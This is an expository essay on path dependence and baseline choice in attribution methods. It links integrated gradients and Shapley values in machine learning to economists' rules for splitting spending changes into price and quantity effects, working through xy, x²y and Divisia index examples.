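# Path dependence and baseline choice in dividing a model's output among its inputs

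## The problem of dividing a product between its factors

Attribution means dividing a change in an output among the inputs that changed with it. An accountant attributes a rise in spending partly to higher prices and partly to larger purchases. An engineer attributes a neural network's classification of a photograph to the photograph's pixels. The resulting set of numbers, one for each input, is also called an attribution. The task is easy when the output is a sum of its inputs, but hard when the output depends on a product, because the output then doesn't determine how much of it each factor produced.

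The standard case is spending, which equals price times quantity. When both rise, some of the new spending exists only because both rose. Diewert (2005), in *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios*, credits Bennet and Montgomery with starting the work on splitting a difference in value into a price part plus a quantity part in the 1920s. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys a good abroad. Its manufacturing department controls the quantity, its procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. The way the change in expenditure is split could decide the two departments' bonuses.

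Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, imagine a model that estimates a patient's probability of developing Alzheimer's disease from a clinical profile and returns a higher probability for one patient than for a standard patient. The problem is to divide this difference among the entries in the profile. If the model is linear, the answer is not in dispute. Each entry accounts for its coefficient times the gap between the patient's value and the standard patient's. If the model multiplies two entries together, the effect of each depends on the value of the other, so no single coefficient measures either effect.

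### A worked example

Let f(x, y) = xy, and suppose x goes from 1 to 2 while y goes from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 6, and this change of 5 must be divided between x and y. The function can represent spending, with x as price and y as quantity, or a very small model with two inputs.

The most obvious procedure is the one-at-a-time rule, which changes the inputs one after another in a fixed order and credits each with the change in output at its step. Suppose the output is the product xy, with x rising from 1 to 2 and y from 1 to 3. If x changes first, the output goes from 1 to 2 and then to 6, so x gets 1 and y gets 4. If y changes first, the output goes from 1 to 3 and then to 6, so y gets 2 and x gets 3. Both calculations apply the rule correctly and both sets of credits add up to 5, but y accounts for four fifths of the change in the first and two fifths in the second.

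Published figures can depend on an unstated order of this kind. In Altarum's *Utilization and Price Drivers of Increasing Health Care Spending (2010-2023)*, utilization growth in the United States is spending growth minus price growth. If we apply that subtraction to the whole change in the example at once, spending growth of 500% minus price growth of 100% leaves 400% for quantity, although quantity grew by only 200%. This is the x-first answer, 1 and 4. The discrepancy is slight when the changes are small. More inputs make the problem worse, since three inputs have 6 possible orders and four have 24. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, complained that economists knew their decompositions were not unique but had largely neglected how much this mattered.

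The averaged-order rule avoids choosing an order by taking the mean of the one-at-a-time results over all orders, so x gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and y gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Game theorists call it the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a product of two factors, it gives each factor its own change times the average of the other factor's old and new values. Diewert and Fox (2017), in *The Difference Approach to Productivity Measurement and Exact Indicators*, give that formula as Bennet's classic split of a change in value into price and quantity parts. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the same averaging to explain why a lender's model scored a declined applicant differently from an accepted one. It measures the effect of each input twice, once with the other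 input at the declined applicant's value and once at the accepted applicant's, and takes the mean. Other rules exist, such as the log-mean rule, which works from the logarithms of the factors' growth ratios and gives x about 1.93 and y about 3.07.

A picture helps to locate the disagreement. Draw spending as the area of a rectangle with sides x and y. The old rectangle measures 1 by 1 and the new one 2 by 3. The added area consists of a strip of area 1 that the rise in x would have added alone, a strip of area 2 that the rise in y would have added alone, and a corner piece of area 1 × 2 = 2 that exists only because both sides grew. With x₀ and y₀ for the old values and Δx and Δy for the changes,

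xy − x₀y₀ = y₀Δx + x₀Δy + ΔxΔy, which here is 5 = 1 + 2 + 2.

The corner is the interaction term, the part of a change that appears only when two or more inputs change together. Moving x first gives the whole corner to y, moving y first gives it to x, and averaging the two orders gives each input half. A three-part account lists the corner separately, with 1 for x, 2 for y and 2 for the interaction.

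Opinions differ on whether that last course is honest or evasive. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends it with the example of instant coffee. The drink needs both powder and water, but a one-at-a-time rule would credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last. Sun and Sundararajan discuss the same term in the analysis of investment portfolios and call it slack. They consider it necessary to make the parts add up to the total, but think it yields no insight.

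Interactions between factors can greatly affect their shares. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) decomposes the 90% fall in the cost of American coal power between 1902 and 1970. The cost of building plants fell by a factor of 5.4, but this accounts for only 12% of the total fall. Its contribution would have been much greater if the other factors had not improved too. The paper treats such cross effects as a general feature of decomposing changes, not a flaw in its method.

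When the output is a sum of functions that each depend on only one input (an additively separable function), there is no interaction term and no dispute over how to divide the output. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives the "uninteresting" example of a company's total profit, with independent divisions as the inputs. Each division contributes its own profit, regardless of the order in which the divisions are counted.

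### Paths and line integrals

The baseline is the reference input from which we measure the change, here (1, 1), and the actual input is (2, 3). A path is a route through input space from the baseline to the actual input, so the two orders in the example are two paths. On a plane with x horizontal and y vertical, changing x first means going right and then up, while changing y first means going up and then right. A path can also slant or curve, but then both inputs change at once, and crediting them separately takes a little calculus.

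The partial derivative of f with respect to x, written ∂f/∂x, is the rate at which the output changes when x changes slightly and y stays fixed. For f = xy, it equals y, so if the quantity y is 3, a small rise in the price x increases spending by three times that rise. Likewise, ∂f/∂y = x. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point.

Now follow the path in tiny steps. At each step x moves by dx and y by dy, and the output changes by (∂f/∂x)dx + (∂f/∂y)dy. The first piece goes to x and the second to y. Adding up one input's pieces over the whole path gives a line integral, and that integral is the input's attribution:

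attribution to x = ∫ (∂f/∂x) dx = ∫ y dx

attribution to y = ∫ (∂f/∂y) dy = ∫ x dy

On the path that goes right and then up, x first increases by 1 while y stays at 1, which gives x a credit of 1. Then y increases by 2 while x stays at 2, which gives y a credit of 4. The one-at-a-time rule is therefore a special case of dividing credit along a path.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For a differentiable function, every smooth or piecewise smooth path satisfies this requirement. By the gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus to line integrals, the sum of the integrals for the individual inputs depends only on where the path starts and ends. Each separate integral, however, can also depend on the route between those points. In the attribution methods survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,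 Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe two paths that disagree input by input as two ways of attributing the same total credit.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest path is a straight line, on which all the inputs move together in proportion from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this straight-line rule to machine learning under the name integrated gradients, and defended the choice of line with a set of axioms. Economists already had the rule as the Aumann-Shapley method of sharing costs, which dates from 1974. It remains the most widely used path method for explaining networks, according to Sarpong and Commey. For a baseline b and an actual input a, with t running from 0 to 1, the formula is

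attribution to input i = (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(b + t(a − b)) dt.

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input i travels. In the example the line is x = 1 + t, y = 1 + 2t, so that

attribution to x = 1 × ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

attribution to y = 2 × ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 3.

Averaging over the orders gives the same figures. The two rules always agree on a product, but Sun and Sundararajan proved that they differ on many other functions.

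Using only the gradient at the input takes less compute than following a path, but it violates completeness. At (2, 3) the partial derivatives are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the distances 1 and 2 gives 3 and 4, a total of 7 for a change of 5. The excess is the corner piece, which this sum counts twice. Using the gradient at the baseline instead gives 1 and 2, a total of 3, which is too low because it omits the corner piece.

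The error grows with three factors and larger changes. In Sun and Sundararajan's purchasing example, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the unit price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final point gives 18, 82.5 and 30. These total 130.5, but expenditure rose by only 86. The straight-line rule gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

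The gradient at the input can also be far too small. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise, even though it alone produced it. Large networks flatten out in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 along the line from a baseline image to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely moves, so most of what integrated gradients accumulates comes from the first part of the line.

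Nobody can do the integral for such a network by hand, so software computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line and averages the results. The formula in Sundararajan and colleagues samples the far end of each interval. On the running example, it gives 2 + 1/m for x and 3 + 1/m for y. With m = 1, these are 3 and 4, the gradient at the input. With m = 20, they are 2.05 and 3.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions roughly add up to the change in output from the baseline, and to take more steps if they do not.

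### Which path, and which baseline

Two choices remain, the path and the baseline, and they are easy to confuse. With the baseline fixed at (1, 1), every path divides the same change of 5, but the shares for x and y can be 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 3 and 2, depending on the path. Moving the baseline generally changes the amount to divide as well. With the straight-line rule, starting from (0, 0) gives a change of 6, with 3 for each input. Starting from (2, 1), where x already has its final value, gives a change of 4, all of which goes to y. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example, with a product of two inputs that both equal 1, and regard neither answer as an error because each belongs to a different comparison.

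The choice of baseline varies by field. An advertiser compares this week with last week, an investor compares a portfolio with a benchmark, and users of image classifiers often start from a black image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it "states the question being asked". The path has no equally natural interpretation when the data consist only of a start and an end.

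Researchers vary the path and the baseline separately. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) contrasts integrated gradients with expected gradients, a method that keeps the straight lines but averages over many baselines. The paper's own method instead changes the path to reflect causal relations among the inputs. In practice, though, changing the baseline also changes the straight line and the intermediate inputs it passes through. Some of these inputs may be impossible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that even a line between two physically possible states may cross regions with no physical meaning.

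## Why the shares depend on the path

The attributions add up to the same total on every path because of the chain rule. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the path, the output changes at the rate

df/dt = (∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dt).

Integrating the left side gives the total change in output, whichever path is taken, and integrating the two terms on the right gives the attributions to x and y. The proof works for any number of inputs, but it constrains only the sum of the attributions.

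In the running example, where f = xy, x's attribution ∫ y dx is the area between the path and the horizontal axis, so x gets more on a higher path. The y-first path crosses from left to right at height 3 and gives x a share of 3, while the x-first path crosses at height 1 and gives x a share of 1. The curve y = 1 + 2(x − 1)² runs between them and gives x a share of 5/3. As Sun and Sundararajan point out, the shares depend only on which points the path passes through, not on how fast it moves through them.

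Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, call the choice of path the main ambiguity in attribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fixing the path also fixes the shares. Their key assumption is that an input's share may depend only on that input's own stream of small credits along the path, which for x is (∂f/∂x)dx. If a second function has the same stream for x and no credits for any other input, the other inputs get nothing, so by completeness x gets the whole change in that function, which is the integral of the stream. Since x has the same stream under the original function, it must get the same share there. This assumption is strong because it excludes any rule that transfers credit between inputs when they interact.

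*FRInGe* (2026) lists several replacements for the straight line in explaining image classifiers. Guided integrated gradients gives priority to inputs with small partial derivatives, blur integrated gradients passes through blurred versions of the image, and manifold integrated gradients follows a surface of realistic images learned by a generative model. Zhang and colleagues also use a generative model to lay out the path. When they trained it from different random seeds, the resulting input rankings had a correlation of only 0.66. A second round of training, which tends to straighten the paths, raised this to 0.88. Their model also supplies the baseline, so the path may not account for all of the instability. When both end points were held fixed, a straight line did about as well as the model's own path on tests of whether the pixels given the most credit mattered to the classifier.

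### The cross derivative

Each part of the area between two paths is weighted by the cross derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y, the rate at which the effect of x changes as y changes. This weight is 1 everywhere for xy, but it can vary for other functions.

Take two paths with the same end points, one running above the other, with x never decreasing on either. While x moves by a small amount dx, the upper path gives x a credit of ∂f/∂x at its own height times dx, and the lower path does the same at its height. The two credits differ by the amount that ∂f/∂x changes between the two heights, times dx. That difference is the integral of the cross derivative over a thin vertical strip between the paths. Vertical stretches of a path add nothing to x's share, because x doesn't move there. Adding up the strips gives

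x's share on the upper path − x's share on the lower path = ∬ (∂²f/∂x∂y) dx dy,

where the double integral covers the region between the paths. Since the total is the same on both, y's share differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. The formula is a case of Green's theorem, the version of Stokes' theorem for the plane. Sun and Sundararajan use it to compare path methods, as do Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*.

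In the running example, the region between the two one-at-a-time paths is the whole rectangle from (1, 1) to (2, 3), which is 1 wide and 2 high and so has area 2. The cross derivative is 1, so x's shares along the two paths should differ by 2, which matches 3 − 1 = 2. The straight line cuts the rectangle into two triangles of area 1, so x's share along that line is 1 more than its smaller share of 1, or 2.

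The integral of the cross derivative over the whole rectangle is also the interaction term. For any smooth function, it equals the output with both inputs changed, minus the two outputs with only one input changed, plus the baseline output. Here that is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. If the cross derivative has the same sign throughout the rectangle, then on any path where neither input reverses direction, x's share lies between the shares it gets when the inputs are changed one at a time in each order.

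Paths that double back have no such limits. If y rises from 1 to 11, then x rises from 1 to 2, and then y falls to 3, x gets 11 and y gets −6, even though y ended higher than it began and a higher y always raises the output. Sun and Sundararajan exclude such paths by allowing only those on which no input reverses direction.

### When the path makes no difference

If the cross derivative is zero everywhere, the double integral is zero and all paths give the same shares. The converse also holds if the cross derivative is continuous. If it is positive at some point in the rectangle between the baseline and the input, it is also positive on a small rectangle around that point. Two paths that coincide except that one passes below the small rectangle and the other above it then give different shares for x. The difference is the integral of the cross derivative over the small rectangle, which is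 positive. If the cross derivative is negative at the point, the same argument applies with the sign reversed.

With more than two inputs, the same argument applies to each pair with the others held fixed. The shares are therefore the same along all paths exactly when every cross derivative is zero. Each partial derivative then depends only on its own input, so integration gives a sum of functions of one input each, which means the function is additively separable.

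The shares can depend on the path even when the one-at-a-time orders agree. For example, the function (x − x²)y is zero at all four corners of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both orders give x and y shares of zero. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives −1/6 to x and 1/6 to y. The cross derivative, 1 − 2x, is positive on the left half of the square and negative on the right. Its integral is zero over the whole square, but not over either of the two triangles into which the line divides it.

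Ward and colleagues use Stokes' theorem, in up to three dimensions, to show one direction of the result, that the path is irrelevant for a twice differentiable function whose cross derivatives are all zero. They also prove that for a separable function f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ..., plus a constant, the only attribution that satisfies their six axioms gives each input the change in its own function. The axioms include completeness and zero credit for unused inputs. This second result also covers functions with jumps, such as decision trees, to which Stokes' theorem doesn't apply.

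Sun and Sundararajan reach the same conclusion from fewer assumptions. They require the attributions for a sum of functions to be the sum of the attributions for each function, and an input to get zero if the function doesn't depend on it. Then only x₁ can get credit for f₁, and by completeness x₁ gets all of it. Their argument doesn't use paths, so even rules that don't come from paths must agree on separable functions if they meet these requirements.

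### From products to powers

When a function includes products of two inputs, the shares depend on the path, but the two best-known rules can still agree. Ward and colleagues prove that the straight-line rule and the averaged-order rule give the same shares for any function that is the sum of a constant, a separable part and terms of the form m·xᵢxⱼ, where m is a constant. With two inputs, the cross derivative is m everywhere, so an input's shares along two paths differ by m times the area between the paths. The straight line halves the rectangle between the paths for the two orders, so it gives each input the average of its shares from those orders.

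For more inputs, each order is paired with its reverse. The surfaces between these two paths and the straight line have opposite orientations, so their contributions cancel. A single order and its reverse are therefore enough to compute the averaged-order shares for such a function. With ten inputs, this requires 2 orders instead of 3,628,800.

The shortcut fails for a product of three inputs. On the way from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), xyz stays at zero until the last input changes, so averaging one order with its reverse gives half each to the first and last inputs and nothing to the middle one. Averaging over all six orders gives each input a third, as does the straight line. Sun and Sundararajan proved that these two rules agree on all multilinear functions, including products of any number of inputs.

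A square is enough to make them differ. Let f = x²y go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. The partial derivatives are 2xy and x², and on the straight line both inputs equal t:

attribution to x = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

attribution to y = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3.

If x changes first, the output stays at 0 until y changes, so y gets all the credit. If y changes first, x gets all the credit. The averaged-order rule therefore gives each input 1/2.

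The gap comes from the cross derivative, 2x, which is larger toward the right side of the square. The diagonal divides the area equally, but the integral of 2x is 2/3 over the triangle below it and 1/3 over the triangle above. The share of x is 0 on the x-first path, and switching to the straight line adds the integral over the lower triangle, which raises the share to 2/3.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, give the rule for a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from its baseline. Integrated gradients divides the product's value in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the inputs that occur in it. For x¹⁰⁰y, with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2, integrated gradients' straight path gives x 100/101 of the total, while the Shapley value's averaging over orders gives it half. They call the equal split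 "unsophisticated, not to mention intuitively incorrect", and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also finds it naive given the function's structure. This objection is more convincing if the exponent is a property of the system than if it only reflects how someone chose to express the inputs.

### How an input is recorded

Suppose a square field has sides of x hundred metres, so its area is x² hectares. If it yields y tonnes of grain per hectare, the harvest is x²y tonnes. One farmer records the length of the side, x. Another records the area, u = x², and writes the harvest as uy. The field, the baseline and the harvest are the same in both records. For the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight-line rule assigns 2/3 of the harvest to the size of the field when size is recorded as x, and 1/2 when it is recorded as u.

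The two farmers followed different paths. A straight line in the second set of records has u = y, which in terms of the side is the curve y = x². This curve runs below the first farmer's straight line, and the first farmer would also find a share of 1/2 along it, since ∫₀¹ 2x · x² dx = 1/2. Recoding an input changes which sequence of fields and yields counts as straight, but it doesn't change the input's share along a given sequence, because (∂f/∂x)dx and (∂f/∂u)du are the same small change in the harvest.

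Other ways of recording the field would move the share further. With x⁴ as the input, the straight line gives the size of the field a share of 1/3, and with √x it gives 4/5. Higher powers push the share towards 0 and higher roots push it towards 1. Any path on which every input rises all the way becomes a straight line if we replace each input value with the time t at which the path reaches it. The straight-line rule therefore determines a path only after someone has chosen the scales.

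The averaged-order rule gives 1/2 and 1/2 in every case because it uses the output only at the corners of the rectangle, where each input has either its baseline value or its final value. Recording the field's area instead of its side length relabels those values but doesn't change the harvest from a given field at a given yield. A recoding can stretch an edge of the rectangle, but a path that changes one input and holds the other still runs along that edge. Ward and colleagues consider this invariance desirable and note that in other path methods, a nonlinear transformation of an input changes the path and therefore the attribution.

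Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, turned this property into a requirement, Ordinality, that shares stay the same under essentially every increasing transformation of the measuring scales. He used it to derive the Shapley-Shubik rule, the cost-sharing name for averaging over orders. Ordinality conflicts with the complaint about x¹⁰⁰y. For nonnegative inputs, x¹⁰⁰y is uy with u = x¹⁰⁰, so a rule that is independent of the scale must divide both in the same way and cannot reward the larger exponent. Rewarding it makes sense if the scale has a meaning of its own, for example because x grows in equal steps. If the scale is a convention, as when sound is measured in decibels or as pressure, the exponent is partly a convention too.

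The straight-line rule does give the same shares when only an input's unit or zero point changes, because straight lines stay straight. This property is called affine scale invariance, and some paths lack it. Ward and colleagues describe serial cost sharing, in which all inputs advance at the same rate until each reaches its final value. In the running example, the path goes diagonally from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and then up to (2, 3), which gives x a share of 1.5. If y is a quantity in tonnes and we count it in half-tonnes instead, x's share falls to 1.25.

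Moving the zero point of an input's scale leaves the shares unchanged only if the baseline moves with it. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that how adding a constant to a network's inputs affects integrated gradients depends on the baseline. A program that always uses zero as its baseline would start from the freezing point of water if temperatures are in Celsius, but from about −18 °C if they are in Fahrenheit.

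Recodings can also mix the inputs, which can change the shares even under the averaged-order rule. With the sum p = x + y and the difference q = x − y as inputs, xy becomes (p² − q²)/4, which is separable, so in the running example p gets 5.25 and q gets −0.25 along every path. This recoding removes the interaction term, but few people want to know how much of a rise in spending came from the sum of price and quantity.

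For signals, inputs that mix values from many points in time, such as frequencies, can be more informative than the points themselves. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network that uses two filters to distinguish slow oscillations from fast ones. When they used integrated gradients to divide the output among points in time, the method highlighted moments at regular intervals, which revealed little about how the network worked. Applied to frequencies instead, it credited only the 1 Hz component for a slow signal and only the 4 Hz component for a fast one, in line with the filters. They conclude that explaining a model's output includes choosing which features to use in the explanation.

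For prices and quantities, the most common alternative scale is the logarithm. A straight line in logarithms means that each input grows at a constant percentage rate. In the running example x = 2ᵗ and y = 3ᵗ, so x gets

∫₀¹ 3ᵗ · 2ᵗ ln 2 dt = 5 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 1.93,

and y gets about 3.07. These are the shares from the log-mean rule. On a product, that rule is the straight-line rule applied to logarithms, and it differs from the plain straight line's 2 and 3 only because the inputs grow by equal percentages along the way instead of equal amounts.

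## The rules economists proposed for splitting a product

Economists encountered the problem when measuring inflation, because they wanted to separate the effect of higher prices on spending from the effect of larger purchases. Their oldest method holds the purchases fixed. In 1707 William Fleetwood, the Bishop of Ely, compared an Oxford student's cost of living with that of a student in 1460 by pricing the same 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth at both dates. Diewert (1988), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, names Fleetwood as the earliest known proposer of the method. It works well if people buy the same things at both dates, but otherwise someone has to decide which date's purchases to use.

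### Laspeyres and Paasche

Laspeyres proposed the earlier basket in 1871, and Paasche the later one in 1874. Their price indexes are ratios, but each has a counterpart for differences. With p for price, q for quantity, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the earlier and later dates, the formulas are

Laspeyres: price effect = q₀(p₁ − p₀), quantity effect = p₀(q₁ − q₀)

Paasche: price effect = q₁(p₁ − p₀), quantity effect = p₁(q₁ − q₀).

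With several goods, the total price effect is the sum of the price effects for each good, and likewise for quantities.

In the running example, the price rises from 1 to 2 and the quantity from 1 to 3, so their product rises by 5. Laspeyres' formulas attribute 1 to price and 2 to quantity, while Paasche's attribute 3 and 4. Neither pair adds up to 5, because Laspeyres' weights are the gradient at the baseline and Paasche's are the gradient at the final point. When a network's output is a product of two inputs, explaining it by its gradient at the input alone therefore amounts to using Paasche's formulas.

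An analyst can get a complete account by mixing Laspeyres' and Paasche's effects, which produces the two one-at-a-time splits. Laspeyres' price effect with Paasche's quantity effect gives 1 and 4, and the opposite combination gives 3 and 2.

Measured as ratios, the price of a single good doubled and its quantity tripled, so spending grew by a factor of 6, and nobody disputes that split. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which has no interaction term. Disputes about ratios start only with several goods, because a price index must then weight them. Irving Fisher's 1922 index, for example, is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. But even for a single good, the ratios don't determine how many of the 5 extra euros a firm should assign to price and how many to quantity.

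### Bennet's midpoint rule

Bennet's rule of 1920 takes the mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche effects:

price effect = ½(q₀ + q₁)(p₁ − p₀)

quantity effect = ½(p₀ + p₁)(q₁ − q₀).

In the example, these are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, the same as under the averaged-order and straight-line rules. According to Diewert, Bennet started from the rate at which spending changes over time, q(dp/dt) + p(dq/dt), and offered the midpoint formulas as approximations for data from two separate dates. The formulas are exact if price and quantity move along a straight line.

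Economists later computed the straight-line integral for functions much more complicated than a product. *Decomposing Simulation Results with Respect to Exogenous Shocks* (Harrison, Horridge and Pearson, 1999) proposed a way to divide the results of large economic models among the policy changes that produced them. It illustrated the method with the product of two variables that go from (1, 1) to (2, 3), where the first variable contributes 2 to the increase and the second contributes 3. For a real model, it proposed splitting each policy change into many small equal instalments and applying one instalment of every change at each step. Software approximates integrated gradients in the same way.

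In their main application, they simulated removing 99 import barriers around the Pacific and elsewhere, grouped into three packages. North America lost $2,252 million in total. The package that opened trade within the Pacific group accounted for anything from a loss of $6,611 million to a gain of $2,762 million, depending on the order in which they introduced the packages. Along the straight line, it accounted for a loss of $973 million.

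Harrison and colleagues called the straight line "one natural path" because every variable changes at a constant rate along it, but they suspected that the best path depends on the model. They also thought the method was too simple to be new and asked readers for an earlier source. Cost-sharing theorists had known the formula since 1974.

### Montgomery's log-mean rule

Montgomery published a different rule in 1929. It uses the logarithmic mean of two positive numbers,

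L(a, b) = (a − b) / ln(a/b),

which lies between their geometric and arithmetic means, and equals a when a = b. De Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, give a short derivation. With v for spending, the definition implies that v₁ − v₀ = L(v₁, v₀) ln(v₁/v₀). Since spending is price times quantity, the logarithm on the right is the sum of ln(p₁/p₀) and ln(q₁/q₀), so

price effect = L(v₁, v₀) ln(p₁/p₀)

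quantity effect = L(v₁, v₀) ln(q₁/q₀).

In the example, L(6, 1) = 5/ln 6 ≈ 2.79. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 1.93 for price, and multiplying by ln 3 gives 3.07 for quantity.

This derivation doesn't mention a path, but the straight-line rule applied to logarithms, which gave the same shares in the example, leads to the same formula for any positive prices and quantities. Spending is e raised to the power ln p + ln q, so its partial derivative with respect to ln p is spending itself. Like price and quantity, spending grows at a constant percentage rate along this path, so at time t it equals v₀(v₁/v₀)ᵗ. The distance that ln p travels is ln(p₁/p₀), so the attribution to price is

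ln(p₁/p₀) × ∫₀¹ v₀(v₁/v₀)ᵗ dt = ln(p₁/p₀) × (v₁ − v₀)/ln(v₁/v₀).

The integral is the average level of spending along the path, and it equals the logarithmic mean. Bennet's rule and Montgomery's therefore differ only in the path. When the price in the example reaches 1.5, the quantity is 2 on Bennet's straight line but about 1.90 on Montgomery's curve. Because the rise in price applies to slightly smaller quantities on the curve, Montgomery's rule attributes 1.93 to price, while Bennet's attributes 2.

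The same formula works for any number of factors. The gap between the rules can be larger when one factor changes much more than the others. In Sun and Sundararajan's purchasing example, where the unit price rises twelvefold, the log-mean rule attributes about 6.2 to the amount, 68.6 to the unit price and 11.2 to the exchange rate. The straight-line path attributes 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1. Under constant percentage growth, the unit price stays low for most of the path, so the increases in the amount and the exchange rate add less to spending.

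### Divisia's index and the recorded path

Bennet's and Montgomery's rules both need data from only two dates, and each implies a path between them. In 1926, François Divisia assumed instead that we know every price and quantity at every moment. Over a short interval, total spending changes by the sum of q dp over all goods plus the sum of p dq. Dividing this change by total spending splits the percentage growth of spending into a price part and a quantity part. The price part is the average growth of individual prices, weighted by each good's share of spending, and the quantity part is the same average for quantities. Integrating each part over time gives Divisia's price and quantity indexes.

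This gives the path an empirical meaning, since it is the course that prices and purchases actually took, but the result still depends on the path. Suppose the price of a good falls from 2 to 1 while households buy one unit a week. Purchases then rise to 3, the price goes back up to 2, and purchases return to 1. The price effects on spending are −1 and +3, and the quantity effects are +2 and −4. Price and quantity are back where they started, but the account shows a rise of 2 due to price and a fall of 2 due to quantity.

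Price indexes that link each period to the next can go wrong in a similar way when there are several goods, a problem economists call chain drift. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, describe it as one of the two main problems in using shops' scanner data for consumer price indexes.

#### When the index does not depend on the path

In a 1973 paper, Charles Hulten connected Divisia's index to economic theory under two conditions. Diewert describes them as optimising behaviour, which means that buyers always choose the cheapest way to reach their standard of living, and a "linearly homogenous aggregator function", which means that doubling all purchases doubles that standard. The cost of living is then the standard of living, u, multiplied by c(p), a function of prices alone.

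Each good's share of spending now equals the rate at which ln c rises with the logarithm of that good's price. Divisia's price part is therefore a small change in ln c, and by the gradient theorem its integral depends only on the starting and ending prices. *Divisia Index* (Hulten, 2018) calls the function that links the index to the underlying economic structure a potential function. Suppose households always spend half their budget on food and half on rent. If food becomes four times as expensive and rent doesn't change, the price index doubles, however prices moved in between.

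Even under these conditions, the money amounts depend on the path. Total spending is the product of a price level c and a quantity level u, so dividing a change in spending between them is the original problem again. Hulten's conditions make the ratios unique, which is enough for a price index, but a firm dividing euros between two departments needs unique amounts.

#### Data from separate dates

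Nobody observes prices and quantities continuously, so statisticians have to approximate Divisia's integrals. Diewert notes that the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes count as approximations. So does the Törnqvist index, which weights each good's logarithmic price change by the average of its spending shares at the two dates. Since the three indexes can differ considerably, Diewert concludes that Divisia's approach doesn't settle in practice which formula to use.

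Oulton (2021), in *The effect of changes in the terms of trade on GDP*, nonetheless argues that Divisia's index is the right framework for national accounts, even if statisticians can only approximate it. He considers Fisher and Törnqvist indexes linked from period to period the best approximations for now.

Hillinger (2007), in *Measurement in Economics and Social Science*, goes further and argues that the Törnqvist index solves the problem of path dependence because it closely approximates Divisia's index on every path where prices and quantities never reverse direction. This is reassuring when the changes are small. If price and quantity both rise from 1 to 1.01, the two one-at-a-time splits differ by only 0.0001 out of a total change of 0.0201. In the running example they differ by 2 out of 5, and we can't use an approximation to decide which is right.

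Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, found that every two-period index results from a line integral along some curve through the space of prices and quantities. An economist who picks an index formula therefore implicitly picks a path.

Suppose a product is price times quantity. The quantity moves from 1 to any number c, then the price moves from 1 to 2, and then the quantity moves from c to 3. The price gets a share of c, and the quantity doubles back if c is below 1 or above 3. Requiring a split to come from a path therefore rules out only splits that don't add up to the total change, unless we also forbid the inputs to reverse direction.

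Balk also cautions that using Divisia's index to justify linked indexes is interesting only if Divisia's index itself has a proper foundation in economic theory.

### Rediscovery in energy and input-output studies

Researchers who study energy use and emissions face the same problem, often with more factors. A country's emissions, for example, might be written as the product of its output, the energy used per unit of output and the carbon released per unit of energy. De Boer and Rodrigues show that many of these researchers rediscovered the older rules under new names.

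In 1998 Sun proposed dividing every interaction term equally among the factors involved, reasoning that they had created it jointly. Albrecht and colleagues derived a method from the Shapley value in 2002, and a year later Ang and colleagues proved that it was the same as Sun's. Dietzenbacher and Los had meanwhile averaged the one-at-a-time rule over all 24 orders of four factors to explain changes in labour costs in 214 sectors of the Dutch economy. All three methods extend Bennet's rule to more factors.

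Siegel had already published the weights for the extension in 1945, for ratios. His formula greatly reduces the computation. Five factors can be changed in 120 orders, but the effect of changing one factor depends only on which of the other four have already changed, and there are just 16 possibilities. The weight is 1/5 for each of the two cases where none or all of the others have changed, 1/20 for each of the eight cases where one or three have changed, and 1/30 for each of the six cases where two have changed.

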